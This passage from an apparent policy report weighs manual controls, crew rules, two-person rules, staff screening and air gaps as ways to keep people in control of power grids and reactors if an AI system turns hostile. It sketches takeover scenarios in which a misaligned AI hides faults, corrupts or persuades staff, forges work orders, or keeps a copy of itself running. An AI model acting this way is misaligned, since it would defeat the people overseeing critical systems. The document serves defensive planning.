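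Coding errors made the tool fail. Slowik also notes that other safeguards might have prevented the damage, so nobody knows how close the plan came to succeeding. But if it had worked, a quick manual recovery would have helped the attackers. Crews who expect a deliberate attack should test the relays before they close a breaker, even if customers go without power for longer.

### Would it work on a more automated grid?

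Ukraine's distribution companies had automated enough for attackers to open breakers remotely, but their crews could still close breakers by hand and knew how to do it. WORLD's *Cyberattack in Ukraine exposes U.S. power grid vulnerabilities* credits the grid's older technology with making this possible. Staffing was probably just as important. SANS and E-ISAC note that distribution companies traditionally keep branch offices for their line crews, which puts crews within driving distance of substations.

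Circumstances also made the 2015 recovery easier. The outage affected well under 1% of Ukraine's electricity demand, and the transmission grid stayed live, so crews were reconnecting small areas to a working system. Restarting a whole country's grid after a collapse is far harder, because operators must bring up power stations and match supply to demand as they add customers. The weather was unusually mild for December. The attackers did not try to destroy transformers or generators, although US government researchers had shown in 2007 that 21 lines of code could wreck a generator remotely.

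SANS warned within weeks of the attack that companies more reliant on automation might be unable to restore large parts of their grids by hand. Zetter's sources told her that many American control systems have no manual backup, and the journalist Ted Koppel said that the United States "can't do the same thing." His claim is probably too sweeping, since high-voltage breakers usually have controls in a cabinet beside them. A large American company might well have working manual controls but too few people to reach and use them safely, particularly as operators lose skills they seldom practice.

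The number of crews rises quickly with the size of the attack. Suppose a crew needs 90 minutes to drive to a substation, inspect it and restore power. To restore 57 substations in six hours, a company would need about 14 crews:

57 × 1.5 ÷ 6 ≈ 14

Restoring 1,000 substations by hand would require 250 crews. Power companies normally borrow crews from each other after a storm, but that would not help much if an attacker hit all of them on the same day. A misaligned AI attempting a takeover would have strong reason to do so, whereas the attackers in Ukraine hit three companies and then stopped.

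### Later attacks in Ukraine and Poland

In April 2022, Ukrainian defenders stopped a new version of Industroyer before it could cut power at high-voltage substations. Another attack caused an outage that began on October 10, the day of mass missile strikes on Ukrainian infrastructure. The security company Mandiant found that Sandworm, a hacking group in Russian military intelligence, had probably opened a substation's breakers with control software already installed at the site. Crews can close a breaker that a hacker has opened unless a missile has destroyed it, but sending them out during an air raid may be too dangerous.

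On December 29, 2025, attackers hit more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, along with a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. Poland's national computer emergency team reported that the attackers damaged controllers where the farms connect to the grid. The distribution companies lost contact with the farms, which kept generating power. At the heating plant, security software blocked an attempt to erase data, and customers kept their heat.

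The Polish case supports SANS's point that equipment can keep running after its operators lose remote control. It also suggests that manual recovery will get harder as grids add wind and solar farms. These farms usually have nobody on site, and crews would have many more places to visit on a grid with thousands of them than on one that relies on a few large power stations.

### What the United States did in response

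Ukraine's recovery inspired two US senators, Angus King and Jim Risch, to propose the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act. They wanted to add analog and human-operated backups to the grid, an approach they called "retro." PubKGroup, a news service on government contracting, reports that an earlier version of the bill would have provided $10 million for a pilot program and $1.5 million for a working group to assess the results.

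Congress passed the act in December 2019 as part of the annual defense bill. It set up a two-year program at the national laboratories to look for new kinds of vulnerability and study ways to isolate the most critical systems, including by using analog and other non-digital controls. The Office of Senator Jim Risch (2019) described the aim as replacing networked systems with less complex connections. But the act did not require companies to install or keep manual controls.

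The Department of Energy created a task force of power companies, manufacturers and laboratories to do the work. It evaluated standards and drew up new categories of weakness in industrial control systems. The department's *CESER's Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force* (2022) reports that by June 2022 parts of this work were being adopted by a standards body and by MITRE, a nonprofit that maintains a widely used list of software and hardware weaknesses. The department's web page, *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force*, lists the final report on the program as "coming soon." Although hand-operated breakers inspired the bill, it has led mainly to work on vulnerabilities, standards and design.

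The design work produced a national strategy for cyber-informed engineering, which the department released in June 2022. Engineers usually design a system first, and others add security afterwards. Under the new approach, engineers consider attacks from the start, as Industrial Cyber explains in *New DOE CIE Strategy builds cybersecurity practices into design life cycle*. Suppose an attacker could use a pump's control software to make a water tank overflow. A security team might add a better firewall, while an engineer could fit a mechanical float switch that cuts power to the pump when the water gets too high, regardless of the software's commands.

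The strategy covers awareness, education, tool development, and existing and future infrastructure. Idaho National Laboratory, which had done much of the early work, followed it in 2023 with a guide for engineers. One of the guide's principles is to plan how a system will keep working after its digital controls fail or can no longer be trusted. Manual operation is an obvious way to keep it working.

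These methods are voluntary and deal more with equipment than with staffing. A power company could follow them carefully, keep a local switch on every breaker, and still lay off the crews who would have to drive out and operate the switches.

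## Licensed operators and minimum crew rules

The law can require a company to employ qualified people as well as maintain working switches. American nuclear plants have had a legal minimum crew on every shift since the 1980s, and companies that run the high-voltage grid must staff their control rooms with certified operators. The nuclear rules are much stricter, but regulators are loosening them for new reactors.

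### The crew in a reactor control room

The NRC published its minimum crew rule in July 1983, in the aftermath of the Three Mile Island accident. The rule distinguishes two grades of license. An operator may work the reactor's controls, and a senior operator may also direct other operators. These are the minimum numbers of licensed people on site during each shift:

| Reactors at the site | Senior operators | Operators | Total |
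|---|---|---|---|
| One, shut down | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| One, running | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Two, both running from one control room | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Two, both running from separate control rooms | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Three, all running from two control rooms | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Three, all running from three control rooms | 4 | 6 | 10 |

Under the NRC's *Conditions of licenses*, a senior operator must be in the control room whenever a reactor is running, and another licensed person must be at the controls of each fueled reactor at all times. Only license holders and trainees may work the controls, meaning equipment that directly affects the nuclear reaction or the power level. Other equipment that could affect either may be used only "with the knowledge and consent" of a licensed operator at the controls.

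These rules restrict which people may run a reactor, but they do not reserve the work for people. Many plants already let automatic systems move the control rods. A reactor also does not stop just because its crew leaves, so the crew rule supports a manual override but does not create a reserved task. A designer could create one by adding a device that shuts down the reactor unless an operator periodically confirms that someone is there. Trains have long used such devices, but in a reactor the device would cause some needless shutdowns.

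### Earning and keeping a license

An applicant for an operator's license must have a medical examination and pass a written exam and an operating test. In the operating test, examiners watch the applicant carry out tasks around the plant and handle faults in a simulator. The federal regulations (eCFR) describe a simulator that copies a particular plant's control room, including its consoles, and works with that plant's procedures.

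The license lasts six years and covers only the plant named on it. Operators train continuously and take an operating test every year and a written exam every two years. To stay active, they must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. An operator who falls short must spend 40 hours on shift under supervision before returning to work, according to the rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Conditions of licenses*.

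Because each license covers one plant, a company cannot quickly replace a crew that refuses to work. That gives operators some power to resist an owner or an AI system trying to keep the reactor running. But it would also be hard for the government to find a relief crew quickly if it needed one.

The NRC has been simplifying this process. According to *The Future of Operator Licensing* (NRC, 2026), the agency has folded its test of general reactor knowledge into each plant's own written exam. A broader proposal from September 2026 would add flexibility in licensing control-room staff, including at existing plants, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026). NRC chairman Ho Nieh says the proposal keeps strong safety margins while "eliminating unnecessary constraints."

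### What the grid standards require

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada. Its staffing standard requires companies to staff their real-time operating positions with NERC-certified operators. Operators earn the certificate by passing an exam and renew it every three years through continuing education.

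A separate standard requires each company to list the tasks its operators perform to keep the grid reliable, train the operators in those tasks, and check at least once that each operator can do them. Companies responsible for the most critical limits on the grid must also provide emergency training using a simulator or similar technology. A single check is a weak guarantee of skill compared with the operating test that reactor operators take every year.

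The standards set no minimum crew and generally do not require a person to take each action. They require the company to act to keep its part of the grid reliable, and it may do much of that through automatic equipment. The clearest exception is for emergencies. Companies must plan for load shedding (deliberately disconnecting customers to save the rest of the grid), and the plan must let operators do it manually. This protects people's ability to act, which goes further than requiring them to be present.

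NERC's standards generally do not cover the local networks that deliver power to homes. The three Ukrainian companies that hackers attacked in 2015 ran networks of this kind. NERC's rules would therefore cover few crews like those who drove out to close breakers in Ukraine, no matter how many certified operators worked in high-voltage control rooms.

A certified operator also needs accurate information. On August 14, 2003, alarm software at the Ohio power company FirstEnergy failed shortly after 2 p.m. without the operators knowing. For more than an hour they believed their grid was in reasonable condition, even as people at neighboring organizations phoned to report problems. About 50 million people lost power in the blackout that followed. The operators were present and had the authority to disconnect customers, which might have kept the blackout from spreading, but they did not see the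 need until too late.

### From fixed numbers to staffing plans

Companies have long been able to ask for exemptions from the nuclear crew table, and *Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests* (Persensky, Szabo and colleagues, 2005) gave NRC reviewers a method for judging them. The most important case so far is NuScale, an American company that designed a plant with up to 12 small reactors run from one control room. The table did not provide for more than two reactors in one room.

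The NRC approved NuScale's design in 2020 with a crew of six licensed operators, and in 2021 it accepted a revised plan with three. That allows one operator for every four reactors, while an ordinary plant with one running reactor needs four operators. NuScale had tested its crews in a simulator, and it designed the reactors to shut down and cool themselves without operators or outside electricity.

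If the operators have little to do in an emergency, adding more of them may not make the plant much safer from accidents. This argument is less convincing if an AI system has taken over the plant's software, because three people are easier to deceive, coerce or incapacitate than a dozen, and they would have to regain control of several reactors at once.

Part 53, the NRC's new framework for advanced reactors, makes this approach routine. The NRC finalized it in March 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC introduces microreactor regulatory framework*. A company that uses Part 53 proposes its own crew in a staffing plan. Once the NRC approves the plan, the company must keep to it.

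The requirements depend on how much a plant's design relies on people. eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* calls a plant a "self-reliant-mitigation facility" if it meets the NRC's criteria for coping with accidents largely by itself. Such a plant needs enough operators to monitor its reactors continually and to ensure that someone is always responsible for them. All other plants are "interaction-dependent," and their owners must use human-factors analysis to show that the proposed crew is large enough.

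Part 53 keeps some valuable protections. eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* requires a plant to show operators directly whether important valves are open or closed, which the misleading light at Three Mile Island did not do. Licensed operators must also be able to start a reactor shutdown immediately "from their location," but the phrase doesn't specify where that is. An operator in another city would have to send the command over a communications link, which an attacker might be able to block.

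Part 53 also lets a reactor change its output automatically in response to outside signals, which the older rules do not permit. eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* allows this if a protection system, an automated controller or an operator can immediately refuse a demand that would threaten safe operation. No person has to approve the change, since either of the automated systems is enough. If a reactor supplied a data center running a misaligned AI, the data center could request more power, and software could grant the request because the reactor could safely supply it. The safeguard would have worked as intended, even though people might have good reasons to refuse.

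### Microreactors with nobody on site

The NRC went further in May 2026 by proposing Part 57, a rule aimed mainly at microreactors. Canary Media's *Top US nuclear regulator is rewriting its rules* describes these as reactors that generate 20 megawatts or less, and notes that none is in commercial operation anywhere. The intended customers include data centers, according to Acharya (2026) in *NRC proposed rule aims for speedier microreactor licensing*.

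The NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) argues that the fixed crew rules would not suit most of these plants. If a design can keep radiation doses below a set limit without operator action, the NRC would class the plant as "operator-independent." Its operators would hold a general license, which takes effect without an application to the agency. The company would train and examine them under an NRC-approved exam program and report their names once a year. They would not need the medical examination that other reactor operators must pass, and the company would not need a full copy of the control room for training.

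An NRC summary says the proposal would permit off-site or autonomous operation. Power Magazine adds that a single licensed operator could oversee a fleet of reactors.

Operators would still have some authority. They would need a way to shut down the reactor immediately, and in an emergency they could depart from the plant's license conditions to protect the public. The NRC wants to keep this emergency authority because it cannot predict every situation a plant might face. But it also expects that at some plants "very long periods may elapse" before anyone has to work the controls by hand, so operators there would have to handle the most unusual emergencies with very little practice.

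Supporters of looser rules argue that a crew designed for a large reactor makes little sense for a small one that can protect itself. The Nuclear Energy Institute (2026), the industry's trade association, lists "no need for exemptions" among the advantages of Part 53. The NRC estimates that Part 57 as a whole would save the industry and the agency between $3.76 billion and $11.84 billion, depending on how it discounts future savings. There is also a safety argument, since giving operators no safety tasks removes the risk that they will perform them badly, as the crew at Three Mile Island did.

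Critics object to the speed of the changes and the reason for them. AI Now Institute's *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations* draws on a November 2025 report by Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf. The institute, which studies the social effects of AI, argues that nuclear projects often take ten to twenty years and cannot safely keep pace with AI development. It wants the federal government to stop treating AI companies' power needs as a reason to weaken nuclear safety rules. It objects to the whole program of deregulation, not to any particular crew size.

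Both sides are mainly concerned with nuclear accidents, and the NRC's test is also based on them. A microreactor might release so little radiation, even in a bad accident, that it would qualify to run without anyone on site. The same reactor could supply a data center that has no connection to the grid, so the power company could not cut off its electricity. If the goal is to keep people in control, the size of a possible radiation leak is the wrong test for whether a plant needs a crew.

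The president's order set November 23, 2026, as the deadline for a final rule. Part 57 was still a proposal in late October, when the NRC finalized its first major change to reactor regulations under the order. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reports that the change lets applicants reuse safety evidence from government reactor projects.

### Why automation leaves people unprepared

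The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers often automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but they automate only the parts they understand well. People are usually left to watch the machine and take over when it fails. This work is harder than the old job, and operators get less practice at it.

Bainbridge gave several reasons why operators who mostly monitor an automated plant struggle to take over in an emergency. Their manual skills fade without use, and they find it harder to recall what they know about the process, because people remember best what they use often. An operator who has been controlling the plant also knows its current state and where it is heading, while someone who takes over suddenly has to work this out during the emergency. Watching the plant is a poor substitute for controlling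 it, because people cannot pay close attention for long to a screen on which almost nothing happens.

She also pointed out that an automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it. If a pump slowly loses pressure, the controller may open a valve a little further each hour, which keeps the readings normal until the valve is fully open. By the time the operator notices, the failure is well advanced. A misaligned AI could deliberately hide faults in the same way.

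Bainbridge thought the first generation of operators at an automated plant might do well because they had experience doing the job by hand, which their successors would not have. She concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice. A company may therefore not save money on training by automating.

Later experiments mostly support her. In 2014, Stephen Casner of NASA and his colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation turned off. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the aircraft mostly well, although they seldom practiced. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a moving map, deciding what to do next and recognizing failed instruments. If operators are similar, a company should worry more about whether they can work out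 what to do than about whether they remember how to use the controls.

A 2025 study of Polish clinics found that after doctors began using AI to look for precancerous growths during colonoscopies, they found growths in fewer patients when working without it. The rate in procedures done without AI fell from 28.4% of patients to 22.4%. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so other changes may explain part of the fall. But the drop appeared within months and among experienced doctors.

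Reliable automation also makes people worse at noticing its mistakes. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, volunteers performed several tasks at once while an automated system watched for engine faults. They caught about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when its reliability kept changing. Volunteers with no other tasks caught nearly all of them, which suggests that a company should not give the person watching an AI system a second job. The NRC already prohibits the senior operator in charge of refueling from having other duties during that work.

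### What drills can achieve

Practice helps, but how much depends on what people practice. In another study, Casner and colleagues gave 18 airline pilots emergencies they had often practiced in training. The pilots responded quickly when an emergency came in its familiar form, but their responses were slower and more varied when the same kinds of emergency came unexpectedly. A 2018 simulator study in the Netherlands found that pilots trained with unpredictable and varied faults coped better with a surprise than pilots trained with predictable ones. A drill that staff know about in advance and that follows a familiar script may therefore be a poor test of how they would perform in a real takeover.

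The 2026 proposal for 72-hour drills without AI uses a chemical plant as its main example. In one early deployment, an AI system from the Japanese company Yokogawa controlled part of a chemical plant for 35 days. If such a system failed, separate safety equipment would still shut down dangerous processes, but the staff might no longer know how to run the plant themselves.

Under the proposal, a plant would decide in advance when staff should turn off the AI or limit it to giving advice. The triggers would include corrupted data, unstable control and a conflict between the AI's recommendations and what operators observe. Console operators could act immediately without consulting a distant AI team. The shift supervisor would decide how long to keep the AI off. Cybersecurity staff would investigate but could not veto an urgent safety decision.

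The plant would then record the crew's errors, the share of staff who have taken part in a drill, and how long the crew takes to reach stable manual operation, with a target of perhaps 30 minutes. After a real failure, the AI would return first as an adviser, while people kept running the process and compared its suggestions with their own decisions.

This is more useful than a general promise of human oversight, because a plant can fail the test. No one has yet shown that it works. To illustrate the likely problems, the proposal describes an imaginary exercise in which a junior operator realizes that he has never run the equipment without the AI. The 72-hour limit is also short, since a crew could get through three days by postponing maintenance and planning work that it would have to do if the AI stayed off for months. And working with the AI switched off is an easier test than working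 while it is still running and sending false readings.

### What a crew rule would have to specify

A rule meant to preserve human control would first have to let the people on shift stop the AI or shut down the plant without a manager's permission, since an AI system could impersonate or persuade the manager. Operators would also need protection from dismissal if they act in good faith and turn out to be wrong. Otherwise many will hesitate, because a false alarm could cost the company millions of dollars.

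A reactor operator can keep a license active by working seven shifts a quarter. That rule made sense when those shifts involved a good deal of manual work, but if an AI system does nearly everything, an operator can meet it with little practice. The rule should instead count time spent running the equipment with the AI off, in the plant where that is safe and in a simulator where it is not. This practice should include some unannounced drills and some in which screens show false information.

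A crew rule should also require independent displays, as American reactor policy does, but these help only if the crew believes them. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators received independent information from people who phoned them, but gave it too little weight compared with their own screens.

The size of the crew should depend on how many people it takes to run the plant by hand. The NRC's newer approach bases the number on the design and the operators' expected workload, so more automation will usually justify a smaller crew. Suppose three people can supervise an automated plant, but running it manually takes ten. If each employee works about 36 hours a week after leave and training, the company needs 14 people to keep three posts filled around the clock:

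3 × 168 ÷ 36 = 14

Keeping ten posts filled around the clock takes about 47 people. If the company employs only 14, it can bring in ten for a single shift but cannot keep the plant running by hand for long. It could station some of the extra people nearby and give them other work, as long as they can arrive before the plant becomes unstable and they practice as often as everyone else.

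## Two-person rules and screening of critical staff

A large, well-practiced crew gives little protection if someone can deceive, bribe or threaten the people on shift. Armed forces and nuclear companies have long guarded against this by requiring two people for the most dangerous acts and screening the staff they trust to perform them.

### How the two-person rule works

A two-person rule requires two authorized people to be present for a critical act or to agree to it first. The American military applies the rule to nearly every operation on a nuclear weapon. Each person must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong, so a guard who knows nothing about warheads would not count. The nuclear security specialist Matthew Bunn notes in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule.

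Equipment can enforce the two-person rule for some acts. In the underground control center for Minuteman missiles, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Maintenance usually relies on the crew to follow the rule.

A two-person rule makes an act harder to carry out, so it suits acts that should rarely happen, but it would weaken a manual override. Suppose an AI system could corrupt 1% of a data center's staff. If opening the emergency breaker takes two people, there is about a 2% chance that at least one of them is corrupt and can block it. If either can open it alone, the AI system has to corrupt both to block it. A sensible rule would let any one person stop the machines but require two people to restart them or bypass a safety device.

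### What a second person adds

If each person has a 1% chance of being corrupt and neither influences the other, both fail together once in 10,000 cases:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

But people who work together do influence each other. If the second person goes along with a corrupt colleague 10% of the time, the pair fails once in 1,000 cases:

0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001

Either figure might be acceptable at one site. Across 1,000 sites, the difference is large:

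| | Second person is independent | Second person follows the first 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failed sites, with one pair at each | 0.1 | 1 |
| Chance that at least one site fails | 10% | 63% |
| Chance that at least one site fails, with five pairs at each to cover all shifts | 39% | 99% |

One corrupt pair does not help an AI system much if it needs hundreds of data centers. But one pair may be enough if the system only needs somewhere to keep a copy of itself running.

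A third independent person would make failure 100 times rarer. But if the third person goes along with the other two half the time, the failure rate only halves. These percentages are assumptions, but they suggest a company should worry more about keeping the second person independent than about adding a third.

### Three screening programs

The US Defense Department screens people who work with nuclear weapons through its Personnel Reliability Program, which dates from the early 1960s. The Energy Department has a similar Human Reliability Program for staff who handle weapons or the material for making them. At civilian reactors, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires companies to screen anyone who will enter the protected area without an escort.

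| Program | Checks at the start | Later checks |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel Reliability Program | Security clearance, personnel file, medical evaluation, interview with the commander | Continuous monitoring by peers and supervisors, new investigation every five years |
| Human Reliability Program | High-level clearance, drug and alcohol tests, medical and psychological evaluation, reviews by supervisors and security staff | Reviews every year, random drug and alcohol tests at least once a year, psychological test every third year |
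| Reactor access authorization | Identity, job history, credit and criminal record, psychological assessment | Observation by coworkers, yearly review by a supervisor, random drug and alcohol tests, new credit and criminal checks at least every five years |

The military requirements come from *Defense Nuclear Enterprise*, a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. The Energy Department's requirements come from its regulations in the eCFR and from its *What Is the HRP?*, which explains the psychological tests.

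Figures on how many people these programs remove are scarce. GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992) reports that the military program covered about 66,500 people in 1990 and permanently removed fewer than 4% a year, or at most about 2,700 people. The reasons included drug and alcohol abuse, negligence, serious criminal convictions and poor health, so the figure is a poor measure of how many people an enemy could have corrupted. For the Energy Department's smaller program, NNSA's *Personnel Security Program*, a web page from the late 2000s, reports more than 9,000 security reviews a year but doesn't give the number of removals.

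The programs screen mainly for addiction, illness, crime and disloyalty to the country, so someone could pass every check and still believe a convincing lie from an AI system. The military program also selects for "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty," according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025). That makes sense for officers who must carry out a valid order promptly, but a technician at a human chokepoint would need to be willing to refuse work, and none of the three programs tests for that.

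Between formal checks, the programs depend on coworkers to report problems, and coworkers often don't. A Pentagon official told GAO that supervisors rarely learned of problems this way. In one Navy case, colleagues knew that a man in the program carried an unauthorized handgun, drank heavily and said he had no problem killing anyone. His supervisors never heard about it, and he killed three people and then himself. The department's revised rules required coworkers to report problems.

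Reactor staff also had a duty to report, but *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes a case in which it did not work. Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008 and had unescorted access, though not to the most vital areas. He called non-Muslim coworkers infidels and warned some of them about a coming holy war, but apparently none of his fellow union members reported him. Yemen arrested him in 2010 for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda.

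### When people rely on each other

*The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), by the political scientist Scott Sagan, warns that adding guards at nuclear sites after the September 11 attacks could make the sites less safe, for three reasons. A new guard might be a traitor. Guards may take less care because they expect others to stay alert, which Sagan called social shirking. Managers who feel safer may also take more risks.

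To illustrate shirking, Sagan assumed that one guard working alone is 75% effective and that each additional guard makes every guard 15 percentage points less effective. Bunn points out that a force of six would then be useless. The same assumptions are much kinder to a pair. Each of two guards is 60% effective, and the chance that at least one does the job is 84%:

1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84

That is better than the 75% for one guard but worse than the 94% that two fully attentive guards would achieve. So even on Sagan's numbers, a two-person rule helps, though less than its designers might expect.

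Bunn also thinks the model is too pessimistic. If each extra guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level, the force never becomes useless. If the reduction is only 5%, the force soon becomes almost perfectly effective. He stresses that no public data show which version is right and proposes mock attacks to find out. A simulation in Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, but it can't show how strong they are at real sites.

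Sagan and Bunn later turned from models to actual cases, one of which looks a lot like shirking. Before Army Major Nidal Hasan killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009, investigators found messages between him and a suspected terrorist. FBI-led teams in San Diego and Washington each believed the other was watching his further messages, but neither was, partly because of faulty information systems.

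### The missile officers who cheated

The officers who hold the launch keys are among the most carefully screened people in the American military. In January 2014, the Air Force revealed that many of them at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on monthly knowledge tests. That March, the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014) reported that the investigation had implicated 100 officers, although investigators could not substantiate the allegations against nine of them. The base had roughly 190 launch officers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom* (2014).

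Four officers had shared test material, some of it in photographs sent by phone. Others used it, and some knew about the cheating but said nothing. The evidence went back to November 2011, and investigators found it only because they were searching phones in a separate drug case. The officers could have reached the 90% pass mark without help, but they cheated to get perfect scores because commanders sometimes used the scores alone to decide promotions.

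The cheating casts doubt on the assumption that the second person acts independently. Everyone at the base faced the same pressure, and for about two years nobody's objection reached the people who could stop it. If both officers come from such a group, the second may well follow the first more than 10% of the time. However, cheating on a test is far less serious than helping someone misuse a missile, and the Air Force said the weapons were never at risk.

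The Pentagon's later reforms mostly reduced paperwork. According to GAO, a January 2015 manual dropped a rule requiring commanders to suspend people immediately on receiving worrying information. The manual also made the commander solely accountable for judging who is fit for duty. This may improve judgment, but it also concentrates the decision in one person.

### What insiders have done

Insiders have damaged nuclear plants as well as stolen from guarded sites. In 1982, a worker at the Koeberg plant in South Africa set off explosives on a reactor's steel vessel before the plant opened. In 2012, someone apparently put coolant into the oil of an emergency generator at San Onofre in California. The generator would have failed if the plant had needed it.

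The Northern Bank in Northern Ireland had a two-person rule for its vault. In 2004, thieves dressed as police officers went to two managers' homes, held their families hostage and forced the managers to help. The thieves took about £26 million. Prosecutors accused one manager of taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. Screening could not have prevented the robbery, because the thieves relied on the managers' love for their families.

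Insiders can also get around a two-person rule by arranging to work together. Two of Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's bodyguards murdered her in 1984. Sagan said in CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), the transcript of a Stanford University panel, that they had conspired to get onto the same detail. Assigning pairs at random would have made that harder.

Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which about 10% of crimes at guarded sites involved several insiders. This figure measures something different from the 10% in the calculation above. Most of the criminals may not have needed a partner, and a two-person rule might have deterred some of them. The figure still shows that conspiracies are common enough to plan for. Yet in a survey of nuclear security experts, nobody rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

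These cases are a biased sample, because when a program keeps out a would-be thief, there is usually no incident to report. They are better evidence of how screening fails than of how often it fails. In a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, 92% of the attacks followed a setback at work such as a dismissal or demotion. A company that uses AI to automate most of its jobs may leave the few people at its human chokepoints angry or afraid of losing their own jobs.

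### An AI system as the corrupter

An AI system could talk to thousands of employees at once and learn which approach works, whereas a human spy usually has to approach them one at a time. It could also talk to both members of a pair and give them matching stories. If it could corrupt 5% of staff, and the second person went along half the time, the two-person rule would fail at 25 of 1,000 sites.

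AI systems are already very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or AI system trying to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a neutral topic instead. In the main experiment, a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

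| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win £1,000. Many returned for two coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them, but it still led them by 4.1 points.

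In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It sent almost 300 words at a time with hardly any delay, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to similar speeds and lengths, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants were also bad at telling which of its claims were false.

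Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found that persuasion is much harder when an AI hides it in everyday use. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for ordinary tasks. For eight weeks, it quietly argued against some users' view of a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This moved support by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

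The hidden arguments had few chances to work, since 40% of the people meant to receive them never did. Those who received them changed their views only slightly more. Users of the persuasive chatbot were also a little more likely to call it biased. But the researchers had told the chatbot to be restrained, and a misaligned AI might not be.

Both studies found that a direct, sustained conversation can change people's minds, but neither involved screened staff or requests to break a rule. Participants lost nothing by changing their opinion about British policy, and very little by giving away a £1 bonus. A technician who bypasses a safety device could lose their job or go to prison, and procedures and colleagues also act as a check. We therefore can't use the average shifts in these experiments to estimate what share of technicians an AI system could corrupt.

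The experiments may also understate the danger. An AI system would need to persuade only the most receptive pair at a site, and it could offer money, make threats or work alongside someone for months. It might not need to persuade anyone, because a loyal technician will carry out a forged work order that looks genuine. The act may also take only a few minutes, so second thoughts the following week would come too late.

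Companies could restrict AI systems used by critical staff to short, slow messages, which removed the AI's advantage in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so auditors could look for it there. The second person in a pair should check instruments and work orders through a channel that the first person's AI system does not control. Managers could draw each pair at random shortly before the task, so that anyone planning to threaten a staff member's family would not know which family to target.

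## Air gaps, one-way links and controls kept off networks

An AI system that can open a valve or breaker over a network does not need to deceive a technician into doing it. Power companies and nuclear plants separate the network that runs their equipment from the one their staff use for email and paperwork. How much this helps depends on whether the barrier is software, which an AI system might defeat, or physical.

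### Three barriers compared

A power plant might have an office network and a control network that runs its pumps. A firewall between them inspects traffic and lets through whatever its rules allow. A data diode is a stronger barrier because it physically lets data flow in only one direction. A control with no data connection, such as a valve that someone turns by hand, is the strongest of the three.

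The table assumes that an AI system controls the whole office network but nothing beyond it.

| Barrier | What can still pass | What maintenance needs | What the AI could read | What the AI could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Any traffic the rules allow, usually in both directions | Software updates and rule changes, often made remotely | Any data the rules let out, and more if it gets in | Anything a remote user could, if it steals a login or defeats the firewall |
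| Data diode facing outward | Outgoing data | Someone on site to install updates on the control network | Any data the plant sends out | Nothing through the diode |
| Hand-operated valve | No data | Someone on site to inspect, lubricate and turn it | Nothing, unless a person or camera reports the valve's position | Nothing, unless it persuades a person or controls a robot |

A plant can set its firewall to let readings out and block incoming commands, but the link still isn't one-way, because the office computer normally replies to confirm that each reading arrived, and the firewall has to let that reply in. The firewall is also a computer, with its own bugs and passwords. In Ukraine in 2015, attackers got past a firewall through the power companies' remote-access connections.

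An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside. A hand-operated valve has one by nature. A computer can have one too, but it still needs updates and will run whatever software someone brings to it. In practice, an air gap can be less safe than a data diode. If staff need the plant's data every day and no link carries it, they will probably copy it onto portable drives, and each drive they plug in could bring malware into the system.

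### How a data diode works

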